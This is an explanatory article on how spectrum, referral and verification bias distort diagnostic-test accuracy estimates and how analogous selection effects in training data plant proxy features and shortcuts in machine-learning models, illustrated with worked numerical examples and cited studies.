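# How the way training data are gathered plants proxy features in machine-learning models

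## What are spectrum, referral and verification bias?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A model meant to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays may instead learn something that went along with pneumonia in the examples only because of how people chose the X-rays, labelled them or checked the labels. Epidemiologists have studied a similar problem in medical tests since the 1970s. A poor test can look excellent in a study, or a useful one worthless, just because of which patients were included and how doctors decided who was ill. Spectrum bias, referral bias and verification bias are the usual names for the ways this happens.

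Carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) is a protein that some tumours release into the blood. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett describe its history as a cancer test in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*. In 1969 researchers reported that 35 of 36 people with known, advanced cancer of the colon or rectum had raised CEA. Healthy people and people with various other conditions had much lower levels. CEA seemed to offer a way to diagnose bowel cancer, and perhaps even to screen for it. But its accuracy fell sharply when others tried it on patients with earlier cancers, other cancers or other diseases of the gut. Doctors stopped using it for diagnosis and screening, but kept it as part of monitoring patients already known to have the disease.

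### Measuring a test

The index test is the test whose accuracy researchers want to know. They compare it with a reference standard, often called the gold standard, which is the best available check of whether the disease is present. This can be a biopsy, an operation or sometimes a long follow-up. The comparison fits into a table with two rows and two columns, and CEA is again a useful example. Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, tested blood from 956 older people in the Australian town of Busselton, who had not been selected for illness, and then went through four years of their health records.

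| | CEA-associated cancer within four years | No such cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA positive | 6 | 38 | 44 |
| CEA negative | 18 | 894 | 912 |
| Total | 24 | 932 | 956 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, which is 6 of 24 (25%) in the first column. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 894 of 932 (96%). Predictive value is the probability that a positive or negative result is correct, and is calculated across the rows. A positive result was correct for 6 of 44 people (14%) and a negative result for 894 of 912 (98%).

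A sensitivity of 25% is far below 35 in 36, but the comparison is a little unfair because the Busselton test had to predict several kinds of cancer up to four years ahead. For colorectal cancer alone, *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers* gives a pooled sensitivity of 53% and specificity of 86%. Even those figures need some caution, since the reviewers rated 40% of their 151 studies at high risk of bias in patient selection.

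Two other measures are common. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), and a ratio of 1 means a positive result carries no information. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to tests that give a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

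### What Ransohoff and Feinstein argued

In 1978 the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why so many medical tests are introduced with optimism and then turn out to be of little use. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, they blamed two faults in the early studies. Researchers had studied too narrow a range of people, often comparing the plainly ill with the plainly healthy. They had also failed to keep reading the test separate from making the diagnosis, so one could influence the other.

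CEA was one of their two examples. The patients in the first study had advanced disease, which is the easiest kind to detect. Problems soon emerged on the non-cancer side of the comparison too. *Tumor biomarkers for diagnosis, prognosis and targeted therapy* recounts that Paul Lo Gerfo and colleagues measured CEA in 674 hospital patients in 1971 and found it raised in many diseases besides cancer. CEA can also be raised in people without any disease. Of the 44 people who tested positive in Busselton, 15 were heavy smokers.

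Their other example was the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, in which a laboratory adds a colourless dye to white blood cells and counts how many turn it blue. Doctors hoped it would reveal bacterial infection. *Routine application of the nitroblue tetrazolium test in the clinical laboratory* compared 56 patients who had a confirmed or presumed bacterial infection with 60 healthy people, the sort of comparison that could have encouraged this hope. But doctors can tell a healthy volunteer from a patient with a serious infection without a laboratory test. They need help telling whether a feverish patient has a bacterial infection or something that resembles one, and a comparison with healthy people doesn't show whether the test can do that. The test is still used, but for a different purpose. Mount Sinai's page for patients, *Nitroblue tetrazolium blood test*, describes it as a screen for chronic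 granulomatous disease, a disorder in which the white cells fail to turn blue.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) illustrates the failure to keep the diagnosis independent of the test with a study that Ransohoff and Feinstein had criticised. The study compared Doppler ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins, and its report gave no indication that the venogram readers were unaware of the ultrasound results. A reader who knows that the ultrasound was abnormal may search the X-ray more closely.

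### Five groups of error

Later writers introduced more names for these biases. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, sorted them into five groups and worked out the direction in which each one shifts the figures. The table below follows their scheme and adds some conditions from Newman and Kohn's later textbook chapter, *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* (2020).

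| Bias | How it arises | Sensitivity | Specificity | When the direction changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | The index test result helps to decide the reference diagnosis | Too high | Too high | No usual reversal |
| Partial verification | The index test result affects who gets the reference standard, and researchers count only those people | Too high | Too low | No usual reversal |
| Differential verification | People with positive and negative results tend to get different reference standards | Too high, if the disease can clear up by itself | Too high, if the disease can clear up by itself | Both too low if the disease becomes detectable only during follow-up |
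| Imperfect reference standard | The standard misclassifies some people | Too high, if it tends to err on the same people as the index test | Too high, on the same condition | Both too low if the two sets of errors are unrelated |
| Spectrum | The cases or non-cases differ from those in ordinary practice | Too high, if the cases are unusually severe | Too high, if the non-cases are unusually healthy | Sensitivity too low with too many mild cases; specificity too low with too many look-alike conditions |

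The evidence behind the table is reasonably good. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent evidence for the effects of partial and differential verification, the reference standard, disease severity, and recruiting cases and non-cases separately. The effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity.

Incorporation bias is the easiest to grasp, and Newman and Kohn call it surprisingly common. A widely used definition of acute pancreatitis requires two of three features, one of which is a blood level of amylase or lipase more than three times the normal limit. A study that uses this definition to measure how well amylase detects pancreatitis is partly comparing amylase with itself. A study with this bias can still be informative if the direction of the error is known. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of plain X-rays for finding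 blocked or broken brain shunts, in which the standard was the final diagnosis of surgeons who had seen the X-rays. This should have made the X-rays seem more sensitive than they were. Their measured sensitivity was still inadequate, so a doctor can safely conclude that a normal X-ray does not rule out a failed shunt.

The effect of an imperfect reference standard is harder to work out because it depends on whether the standard and the index test err on the same people. Kohn and colleagues think they usually do, because mild disease is hard to detect by any method. Among 212 patients with a severe cough, 27 really had whooping cough. Bacterial culture, the traditional standard, detected 8 of them, and a newer genetic test detected 10, a sensitivity of 37%. Five of the eight culture-positive patients also tested positive on the genetic test, so its sensitivity appeared to be 62.5% when measured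 against culture. Its specificity appeared lower than it really was, because infections that it found and culture missed were counted as false positives.

### Spectrum: which cases and which non-cases

B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP) is a hormone that rises in the blood when the heart is under strain. Emergency doctors use it to detect acute heart failure in people who arrive short of breath. In the study that Kohn and colleagues discuss, 842 patients did not have acute heart failure, but 72 of them had a chronically weak left ventricle and were breathless for another reason, such as bronchitis. Their BNP averaged 346 picograms per millilitre, against 110 in the other 770, which made them harder to distinguish from patients with acute heart failure. Specificity was 76% with these 72 patients included and would have been about 82% without them. The test and cut-off are the same in both calculations,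 and only the mix of patients without acute heart failure differs.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why this happens. Many diseases are defined by a threshold on a continuous scale, as diabetes is by fasting glucose. Any measurement has some error, which matters most for people close to the threshold. Someone far above it will still test positive, but someone barely above it may test negative. A test's sensitivity therefore depends on how many of the sick are near the threshold, and its specificity on how many of the well are.

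In each of two simulated populations, 20% of people had the disease. Where the trait followed a single bell curve, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. Where the trait formed two separate humps, as it might if researchers took cases from a hospital and controls from the community, the sensitivity was 98% and the specificity was 99%.

In their example, a family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. One published study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. The other tested a cross-section of the general population and reported 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. Of 1,000 of the doctor's patients, 100 have an infection and 900 do not. If the clinic study is right,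 the test will correctly flag 97 people and wrongly flag 27, so a positive result is right 78% of the time. If the population study is right, the test will correctly flag 72 and wrongly flag 72, so a positive result is right 50% of the time. A doctor who believes the clinic study will therefore give many people antibiotics they do not need if the population study is the accurate one.

A study can also narrow its spectrum by excluding ambiguous results. Two small studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg, with 146 patients in total, found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. A third study, which enrolled 183 consecutive patients and required the doctor doing the scan to answer yes or no each time, found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Kohn and colleagues suspect, but cannot show, that the first two studies left out ambiguous scans.

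Some researchers dislike the word "bias" here. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because tests perform differently in different groups of people, and they point out that Ransohoff and Feinstein never used the term "spectrum bias". Pavlou and colleagues correctly add that an estimate from a narrow group is valid for that group. But "spectrum bias" is a fair name for the error of applying that estimate to a different group, where the cases or non-cases are less extreme than those in the study or differ in some other way.

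### Verification: who gets the definitive check

Reference standards are often expensive, painful or dangerous, so doctors reserve them for people they already suspect have a disease. Counting only the people who get the reference standard can cause partial verification bias. Suppose 100 people with the disease and 100 without it take a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. The test will give 80 true positives, 20 false positives, 20 false negatives and 80 true negatives. If doctors biopsy everyone with a positive result but only a random quarter of those with a negative result, and researchers count only the people biopsied, they will have 80 true positives, 20 false positives, 5 false negatives and 20 true negatives. Sensitivity will appear to be 80 out of 85, or 94%, and specificity 20 out of 40, or 50%.

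The predictive values in this example stay at 80% because the biopsied quarter is a representative sample of the people with negative results. In real clinics, the tested group is seldom representative. In Newman and Kohn's example of jaundiced newborns, a doctor may order a blood test for a baby who hardly looks yellow because of some other known risk. Among babies who look well, those who get tested are then more likely to be ill than those who don't, so a negative finding appears less reassuring than it is.

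The most extreme example Newman and Kohn know of concerns appendicitis. A study of 1,366 children found that pain in the lower right of the abdomen was 96% sensitive for appendicitis but only 5% specific: 96% of the children with appendicitis had the pain, and so did 95% of those without it. The likelihood ratio was 1.0, which would make this classic sign worthless. But the reference standard was an examination of the removed appendix, so every child in the study had had the operation. Most children with pain elsewhere had not had surgery and were therefore left out. The study actually showed that children rarely get an appendectomy without pain in the lower right of the abdomen.

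One remedy is to include every child whom doctors examined for appendicitis and to follow those who had no operation. But follow-up then becomes a second reference standard alongside surgery, which introduces differential verification bias. Suppose a child has mild appendicitis that would clear up untreated. If the pain is in the expected place, the surgeon operates and finds an inflamed appendix. If the pain is elsewhere, the child goes home and recovers. Either way, the location of the pain appears to have correctly predicted whether the child had appendicitis.

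Newman and Kohn calculate the size of the effect for ultrasound diagnosis of intussusception, a condition in which one part of a child's bowel slides into another. The published data gave a sensitivity of 93%. But most of the children with a negative scan were only observed, and if about a tenth of those observed had an intussusception that resolved on its own, sensitivity falls to 76%. They consider the reverse error, in which the first biopsy misses a fast-growing tumour that becomes apparent later, a much smaller problem.

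Experts can disagree about whether using a second standard does any harm. In PIOPED, a large American study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries), 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 55 of them got the definitive angiogram, an X-ray of those arteries, and 5 of the 55 had a clot. The investigators followed the other 76, and none developed an embolism. Jaeschke and colleagues count the followed patients as clot-free, which means a normal or nearly normal scan correctly rules out a clot 96% of the time. Kohn and colleagues treat 96% as an upper limit, because some of the 76 might have had a clot that an angiogram would have shown. The figure is 91% if only the 55 patients who had angiograms are counted. The disagreement is about what the scan is supposed to find. Jaeschke and colleagues want to know about clots that would go on to cause trouble,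 and a year of follow-up without an embolism is good evidence that a patient had none of those.

### Two meanings of "referral bias"

Kohn and colleagues give "referral bias" as another name for partial verification bias, along with "ascertainment bias" and "work-up bias", and *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* does the same. The referral is from the index test to the reference standard. Newman and Kohn note that some authors also use "referral bias" for differential verification.

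Other writers mean an earlier referral, the one that brings a patient to the clinic where the study takes place. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a "referral filter", and Pavlou and colleagues warn that local referral habits can remove some kinds of patient before a study begins. Both problems can affect the same data. In *Performance of ACR TI-RADS and the Bethesda System in Predicting Risk*, a study of thyroid lumps at a large children's hospital, the researchers used surgery to establish which lumps were cancerous, so they left out children whom doctors had only monitored. They add that doctors in the community may have filtered out benign cases before they reached a specialist centre.

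Both kinds of referral bias affected a scan of the exercising heart. Brady, Thrall and colleagues (1979), in *Exercise radionuclide ventriculography*, compared the scan with an X-ray of the coronary arteries in 89 patients. The scan was abnormal in 65 of the 70 people with diseased arteries and in nobody whose arteries were normal, which gives a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 100%. Specificity fell as the scan came into general use. The people whom doctors sent for it were now more likely to have heart disease, and an abnormal scan became a reason to order the X-ray. Cardiologists came to call the change in who was sent for the scan "pretest referral bias" and the change in who went on to the X-ray "post-test referral bias".

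From here on, "referral bias" refers only to the pretest kind, the error that arises because someone decides whom to send to the place where data are gathered. The post-test kind is called partial verification bias.

### From judging a test to training a model

In machine learning, the counterpart of the disease is the target, which is whatever the developers want the model to detect or do. A proxy feature is one that correlates with the target in the training data but is not the target itself. The lettering that one hospital prints on its X-rays would be a proxy feature for pneumonia if most of the pneumonia cases came from that hospital. The collection pathway is the sequence of steps by which an example comes to exist, enters the training data and gets its label or reward. In the appendicitis study, a child had a stomach ache, a doctor suspected appendicitis, a surgeon operated and a pathologist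 wrote a report. A child could drop out at any step before the last.

The medical lists of biases were written to help readers decide whether to believe the published accuracy of a finished test. A bad study misreports that accuracy without changing the test, but a model learns from its examples and can pick up their faults.

Newman and Kohn discuss a contest between programs that look for breast cancer in microscope slides of lymph nodes. The contestants trained their programs on 270 slides, and the organisers tested them on another 129. The best program reached an AUC of 0.994, while eleven pathologists working at a normal pace averaged 0.810. The reference standard was not wholly objective, since an expert pathologist decided which slides showed an obvious tumour. Newman and Kohn remark that if the expert was sometimes wrong, the best programs seem to have been wrong on the same slides.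 That is what one would expect of programs trained on labels with the same errors.

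## How does the selection of examples turn an irrelevant feature into a predictor?

A badly chosen set of examples can give developers a wrong estimate of a model's accuracy, and it can also make the model learn a wrong rule. An example from medicine shows that the estimate can be badly wrong while the rule is still right.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagine a cancer screening programme in which 500 people have a scan. Of the 100 people with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% (50 of 55) and a specificity of 58% (35 of 60). A standard correction by Begg and Greenes, which assumes that only the scan result influenced who had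 a biopsy, gives 57% and 91% for the whole group. Counting only the biopsied patients therefore makes the scan seem to miss fewer cancers and raise more false alarms than it does.

Suppose a model learns from the 115 biopsied patients, with the scan result as its only feature. It will learn that the chance of cancer is 67% after an abnormal scan (50 of 75) and 12.5% after a normal one (5 of 40). Both figures are correct for all 500 people because, among those with the same scan result, people with and without cancer were equally likely to have a biopsy. The model therefore learns the right rule, even though abnormal scans are far too common in the training data, which also give the wrong accuracy.

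### How selection changes the odds

Let Y be the target, with Y=1 for ill and Y=0 for healthy. Let x be the features that the model sees, and let S=1 mean "selected", which is to say that the example reached the training data. The odds of illness are the probability of being ill divided by the probability of being healthy, so a risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. For people with features x:

odds of illness in the selected data = true odds of illness × P(S=1 | x, Y=1) / P(S=1 | x, Y=0)

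Among people with features x, the share who are ill and selected is P(Y=1 | x) × P(S=1 | x, Y=1), and the share who are healthy and selected is P(Y=0 | x) × P(S=1 | x, Y=0). Dividing the first by the second gives the formula. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) covers the general case, with any number of classes.

The fraction at the end can be called the selection ratio. It is how many times more likely an ill person is to be selected than a healthy person with the same features. In the screening example it is 1 for both scan results. A feature is planted when the selection ratio varies with it, because the odds of illness in the data then rise and fall with the feature for reasons that have nothing to do with illness. (The same variation can also hide a real link, or reverse it.)

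Medical statisticians also need this ratio. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, describes a way to correct accuracy figures when ill people are more likely to be checked than healthy people with the same test result. The method requires the ratio for each test result, but Alonzo warns that it is usually unknown in practice and may be hard to estimate.

### Selection on the features or on the target

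In the simplest case, selection depends only on the features. For example, a hospital might discard every blurred X-ray, regardless of the patient. The selection ratio is then 1 for every x, so the rule in the selected data is the true one. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) restates a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that selected data alone give the true probability of Y given x only if selection is independent of Y once x is known.

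Even in this case, estimates can be imprecise if few people were checked. The 12.5% risk after a normal scan rests on only 40 biopsies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 27%. If doctors had found one cancer among those 40 people instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87% instead of 77%. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive check, mostly those with high test results. Its AUC estimate was about as imprecise as one from a fully checked study of 100 people. And if the pathway leaves out a group completely, the data can't show how the rule works for that group.

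The other caveat is that a model too simple to fit the true relationship everywhere will tend to fit it best where it has the most examples, so a change in the mix of examples changes the rule it learns. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, simulated patients of different ages and trained two classifiers on a mostly younger group. The classifier restricted to a straight boundary did poorly on older patients, while the one that could draw a curve did well. They also predicted who smoked from the records of 90,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and a flexible model beat a linear one whether or not the training and test groups differed in age. Choosing a simpler model as a precaution can therefore make predictions worse. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* states that selection on the features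 is harmless only if the features include everything that predicts the class and the model can express the true rule.

Selection on the target alone multiplies everyone's apparent odds by the same factor, so it doesn't make an irrelevant feature predictive. Suppose researchers keep every ill person and one in nine of the healthy. The selection ratio is 9 for everybody, so someone with a true risk of 10% appears to have a risk of 50%. A model trained on these data will overestimate everyone's risk, but developers can correct this if they know how common the disease really is. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) points out that developers often cause this shift themselves, by balancing the classes before training or by picking out the patches of an image that contain a lesion.

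### Selection on both

An irrelevant feature becomes a predictor when selection depends on the feature and the target together. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 are ill, and half of the ill and half of the healthy have an irrelevant mark, such as a label in the corner of their X-ray. The dataset includes 90% of the marked ill, 10% of the unmarked ill, 10% of the marked healthy and 90% of the unmarked healthy. This could happen if one clinic labels its X-rays and sends in mostly ill patients, while another doesn't label them and sends in mostly healthy ones. Real hospitals have produced data much like this.

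| | Ill | Healthy | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people with the mark | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| All people without the mark | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Selected people with the mark | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| Selected people without the mark | 5 | 405 | 1.2% |

The formula gives the same answer. The true odds of illness are 1 to 9 for everyone. For people with the mark, the selection ratio is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. For people without it, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, and the odds become 1 to 81. In the selected data, a mark that carries no information about illness separates a group at 50% risk from a group at about 1%.

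Selection that depends on both the feature and the target doesn't always make the feature a predictor. Suppose the pathway keeps half of the marked people and all of the unmarked. A separate step then ignores the mark and keeps all of the ill and a fifth of the healthy. The selection ratio of ill to healthy is 5 with or without the mark, so the mark still doesn't predict illness. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) give the general condition in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*. If the two influences on selection multiply exactly, no association appears. If their joint effect is larger than the product, the feature and the target become positively associated in the sample, and if it is smaller, they become negatively associated.

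### Selection on something the model cannot see

The most awkward case is selection on a variable missing from the features. In another simulation by Dockès and colleagues, a model estimates the volume of a tumour from a CT scan. Doctors inject a contrast agent to make tissue stand out, and the simulated image's value is the tumour's volume plus the dose of the agent plus noise. Patients who got a low dose are less likely to enter the training data.

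The pathway has removed many of the low-dose patients, and this biases the model even though the dose has nothing to do with the size of the tumour. Any given image value could come from a large tumour with a low dose or a smaller tumour with a high dose, and the training data now contain too few of the first kind. The model therefore learns to underestimate tumour volume, and the error will appear when it is used on patients with the full range of doses. If only one hospital dropped its low-dose patients, that hospital's label would also become a planted feature, because a scan with the label would on average show a smaller tumour than a scan without it that had the same image value.

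Doctors' judgement often affects which patients enter the training data. When newborns are checked for jaundice, doctors test some of the paler ones because of other risks. Ill babies are therefore over-represented among the pale babies in the data, and a model that sees only skin colour cannot detect or allow for this.

### Selection on a common effect

A small diagram shows what happened to the 1,000 people. Each arrow means "influences".

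```
mark  ───→  selected  ←───  illness
```

Epidemiologists call "selected" a collider because the arrows from the mark and the illness both point to it. No arrow joins the mark to the illness, and in the whole population neither helps predict the other. They become associated only among the selected people, and the model is trained on data from those people alone.

Griffith and colleagues illustrate this with a prestigious school that admits pupils for academic ability or sporting ability. The two are almost unrelated in the general population but strongly related among the pupils, because a pupil who is bad at sport must have got in for academic ability. The same thing happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when tests were scarce and went mainly to health workers and to people ill enough to be in hospital. Health workers could get a test with mild symptoms or none, while other people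 needed severe symptoms. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* recounts that studies using these tests made health work appear to protect against severe disease. A model trained on the same data to predict severity would have learned the same association.

An association produced this way can change a lot when the selection changes. In data from a British symptom-tracking app, people who took ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, were twice as likely to report COVID-19. In an earlier, smaller dataset from the same app, their odds of reporting it were more than four times as high. Among users who had been tested, the drugs appeared mildly protective. These analyses covered the same drugs but different groups of people. The app's researchers found that non-random sampling was enough to explain the association, though this does not prove that it was the cause.

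The influences on selection can also be indirect. *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (Zhu, Sabri and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example of nine people whom a model must classify as high or low risk for future crime. Three of the five young people are high risk, and so are two of the four older people, so age is a weak predictor of risk. The police have records of only six people, and who gets recorded depends on where people live and on their social background, not directly on age or risk. Among those six, all three young people are high risk, but only one of the three older people is.

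*Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey, 2020) applies the same diagram to photographs. People photograph dogs on walks and cats on the sofa, although both animals spend time indoors and outdoors. The pathway excludes the photographs that nobody takes, so the background of a picture becomes a predictor of the animal.

Some of that link might exist without any selection by photographers. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates "world-induced" from "sampling-induced" correlations. Waterbirds are found near water more often than landbirds are, so a watery background would be informative even in a perfectly random sample. If a photographer's signature appears only on pictures of waterbirds, that correlation comes entirely from sampling. The odds formula also covers mixtures of the two. If photographers prefer waterbirds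 that are on the water, the selection ratio makes a real link stronger, and sampling accounts for the added strength.

### Why more data from the same pathway does not help

The formula does not include the number of examples, so gathering more of them in the same way does not correct the estimate. With 500 selected people, the 50% risk among those with the mark has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 50,000 people from the same pathway, the margin would shrink to about 1 point, but the estimate would still be 50% when the true risk is 10%.

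The usual way of testing a model doesn't expose the error either, because developers normally measure accuracy on a random part of their data that they set aside, and the same pathway produced that part. In the selected data, the mark has a sensitivity of 90% (45 of 50) and a specificity of 90% (405 of 450) as a test for illness. In the whole population both are 50%, no better than chance. The selection therefore produces a wrong rule and also makes it look accurate. Data that someone else gathered are a better check, though Dockès and colleagues warn that independent studies can share a fault. For example, if patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit for one study, they are probably hard to recruit for others.

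### When the best predictor has to use the mark

So far the mark has been the only feature. A real X-ray also shows the lungs, and it isn't obvious why a model would use a label in the corner if it can detect the disease.

A model sometimes has to use the mark to predict the training data well. Suppose that 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a shadow on the lung, whether or not they have the mark, and that the shadow itself has no effect on selection. In the whole population, a person with a shadow has a 47% chance of being ill. In the selected data, the chance is 89% for someone with both the shadow and the mark, and 9% for someone with the shadow alone. A model that learns this difference will give an unmarked patient with a shadow about a 9% chance of being ill, when the chance in the whole population is 47%.

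D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. Because of how the data were selected, accuracy on the training distribution conflicts directly with the behaviour that the developers want. The training itself worked correctly, and any other successful training run on the same data would produce a model with the same defect.

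But if the shadow appears in every ill person and in no healthy one, the true odds of illness are infinite or zero, and multiplying or dividing them by 9 makes no difference. A model that used only the shadow would then make no errors, in the selected data or anywhere else. D'Amour and colleagues think many perception tasks are like this, since a photograph of a cat usually contains plenty of evidence that it is a cat. Models take shortcuts in such tasks anyway, so the selection of the data can't be the whole explanation.

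### Several rules that fit equally well

Part of the explanation is what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. If every ill person in the data has the mark and no healthy person does, a model that relies on the lungs and one that relies on the mark will have identical scores, so nothing in the data favours the one the developers wanted.

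An epidemic is a simple example. Early on, infections grow at a rate that depends on how fast the disease spreads minus how fast people recover. The early counts can be used to estimate that difference, but not either rate separately. Two models can therefore match the early counts perfectly and still predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in real data. Many genetic variants are so closely correlated that researchers group them into clusters and use one variant to represent each. The team built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, choosing different representatives each time, and trained them on British participants in the UK Biobank. All 1,000 performed about equally well on other British participants. Their performance varied much more on participants from other backgrounds, and was only weakly correlated with their performance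 on the British group (a rank correlation of 0.135). The team also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the arbitrary choices made during training. All 50 scored within about a tenth of a percentage point of 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, but they differed in how well they classified altered images.

Underspecification explains how a model can end up using a planted feature that it doesn't need, but it doesn't explain why the choice between the lungs and the mark is often fairly predictable. If underspecification were the only cause, the choice would be more or less random.

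### Simple features win

Networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. In a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, each image combined two pictures. Images in one class showed a handwritten 0 and a car, and images in the other showed a handwritten 1 and a truck, so either half was always enough to identify the class. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that the trained networks used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle made no difference to their predictions. Larger networks and several techniques meant to improve robustness did not change this. The 2026 paper also reports that a method that selects a network's highest-ranked components can find networks that attend to the vehicles, so the harder feature is learnable, even though networks trained in the ordinary way tend not to use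 it.

Darlow and colleagues tracked how a network came to rely on a planted feature during training. They took pictures of handwritten digits and set one pixel in the top row of each to a fixed value, choosing the pixel's position according to the digit. They measured the gradients, which determine how strongly each part of the input affects the next adjustment to the network. At the start, the gradients were larger for the digit itself, but after 230 rounds of adjustment they were larger for the planted pixels. The trained network did no better than chance on test images.

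The usual explanation is that once a model has learned a feature that gives the right answers, little error remains for training to correct, so the model stops learning other features. Researchers call this gradient starvation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports it in tasks where texture matters. The networks often relied on a few coarse patterns in the image, although a larger number of fine patterns would have predicted better.

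LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a small network can favor a shortcut over the true rule. Each example is a long list of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither is useful alone. The third entry is a shortcut that matches the label in most examples, and the rest are noise. The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of making small corrections from random batches of examples. Its reliance on the shortcut grows exponentially at first. Soon it gets most examples right by a wide margin, so learning slows and the true rule remains suppressed.

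Their theorem covers an extreme case, in which examples that contradict the shortcut become ever rarer as the lists get longer. Accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong, even when the data would be enough to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. Preliminary evidence suggests that when contradicting examples make up a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut, with separate groups of units for each.

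### How easily a feature is extracted

Simplicity is one of several things that make a feature easy to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. They built artificial data with two features and controlled both properties. The more predictive feature, which they called the core, gave the right label 90% of the time. They then made the other feature stronger in the input and measured how much each model relied on it, compared with the best possible classifier for the same data. They needed this baseline because the two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier would sometimes use the less predictive one.

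Networks preferred the less predictive feature when it was sufficiently more available than the other. In one set of experiments, that feature was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong in the input as the other, and deeper networks relied on it more. Linear models showed almost no such preference, but one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. Researchers also proved that an approximation of a wide two-layer network is always biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features.

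In images, size is enough to make a feature available. When Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class, a standard image network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less predictive. They also trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the bird indicated the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much faster than an ideal classifier's. Making the bird larger or removing the colour from the background raised that accuracy. A bold label in the corner of an X-ray is probably much more available than a faint shadow on the lung.

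A recent result links availability to the collection pathway. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with a core feature of strength β<sub>c</sub> and an irrelevant feature of strength β<sub>s</sub>, which matches the label with probability α. What the model learns about the examples where the two features disagree depends on whether

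β<sub>s</sub>(2α − 1) > β<sub>c</sub>

If the model's weights start at zero, the two sides of the condition are proportional to the first correction that training makes to each feature's weight. In the population of 1,000 people, the mark matches the illness half the time, so 2α − 1 is zero and the condition can never hold. In the selected data, the mark matches the illness 90% of the time, so 2α − 1 is 0.8 and the condition holds if the mark is more than 1.25 times as strong as the signs of disease. Since Hermann and colleagues found little lasting bias in linear models, the condition is best read as describing which feature the model learns first.

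A skewed selection of examples may raise a feature's availability as well as its predictivity, though the two are separate ideas. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a shortcut while varying its correlation with the true label, and a stronger correlation made the shortcut more available.

### When simplicity bias helps

A preference for simple features does harm only if the planted feature is the simpler one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer training method that makes models learn features more evenly, again on recognising handwritten digits with a planted pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the model learned mainly from the digit. When the pixel was bright, the SGD-trained model learned mainly from the pixel instead, and Muon did better.

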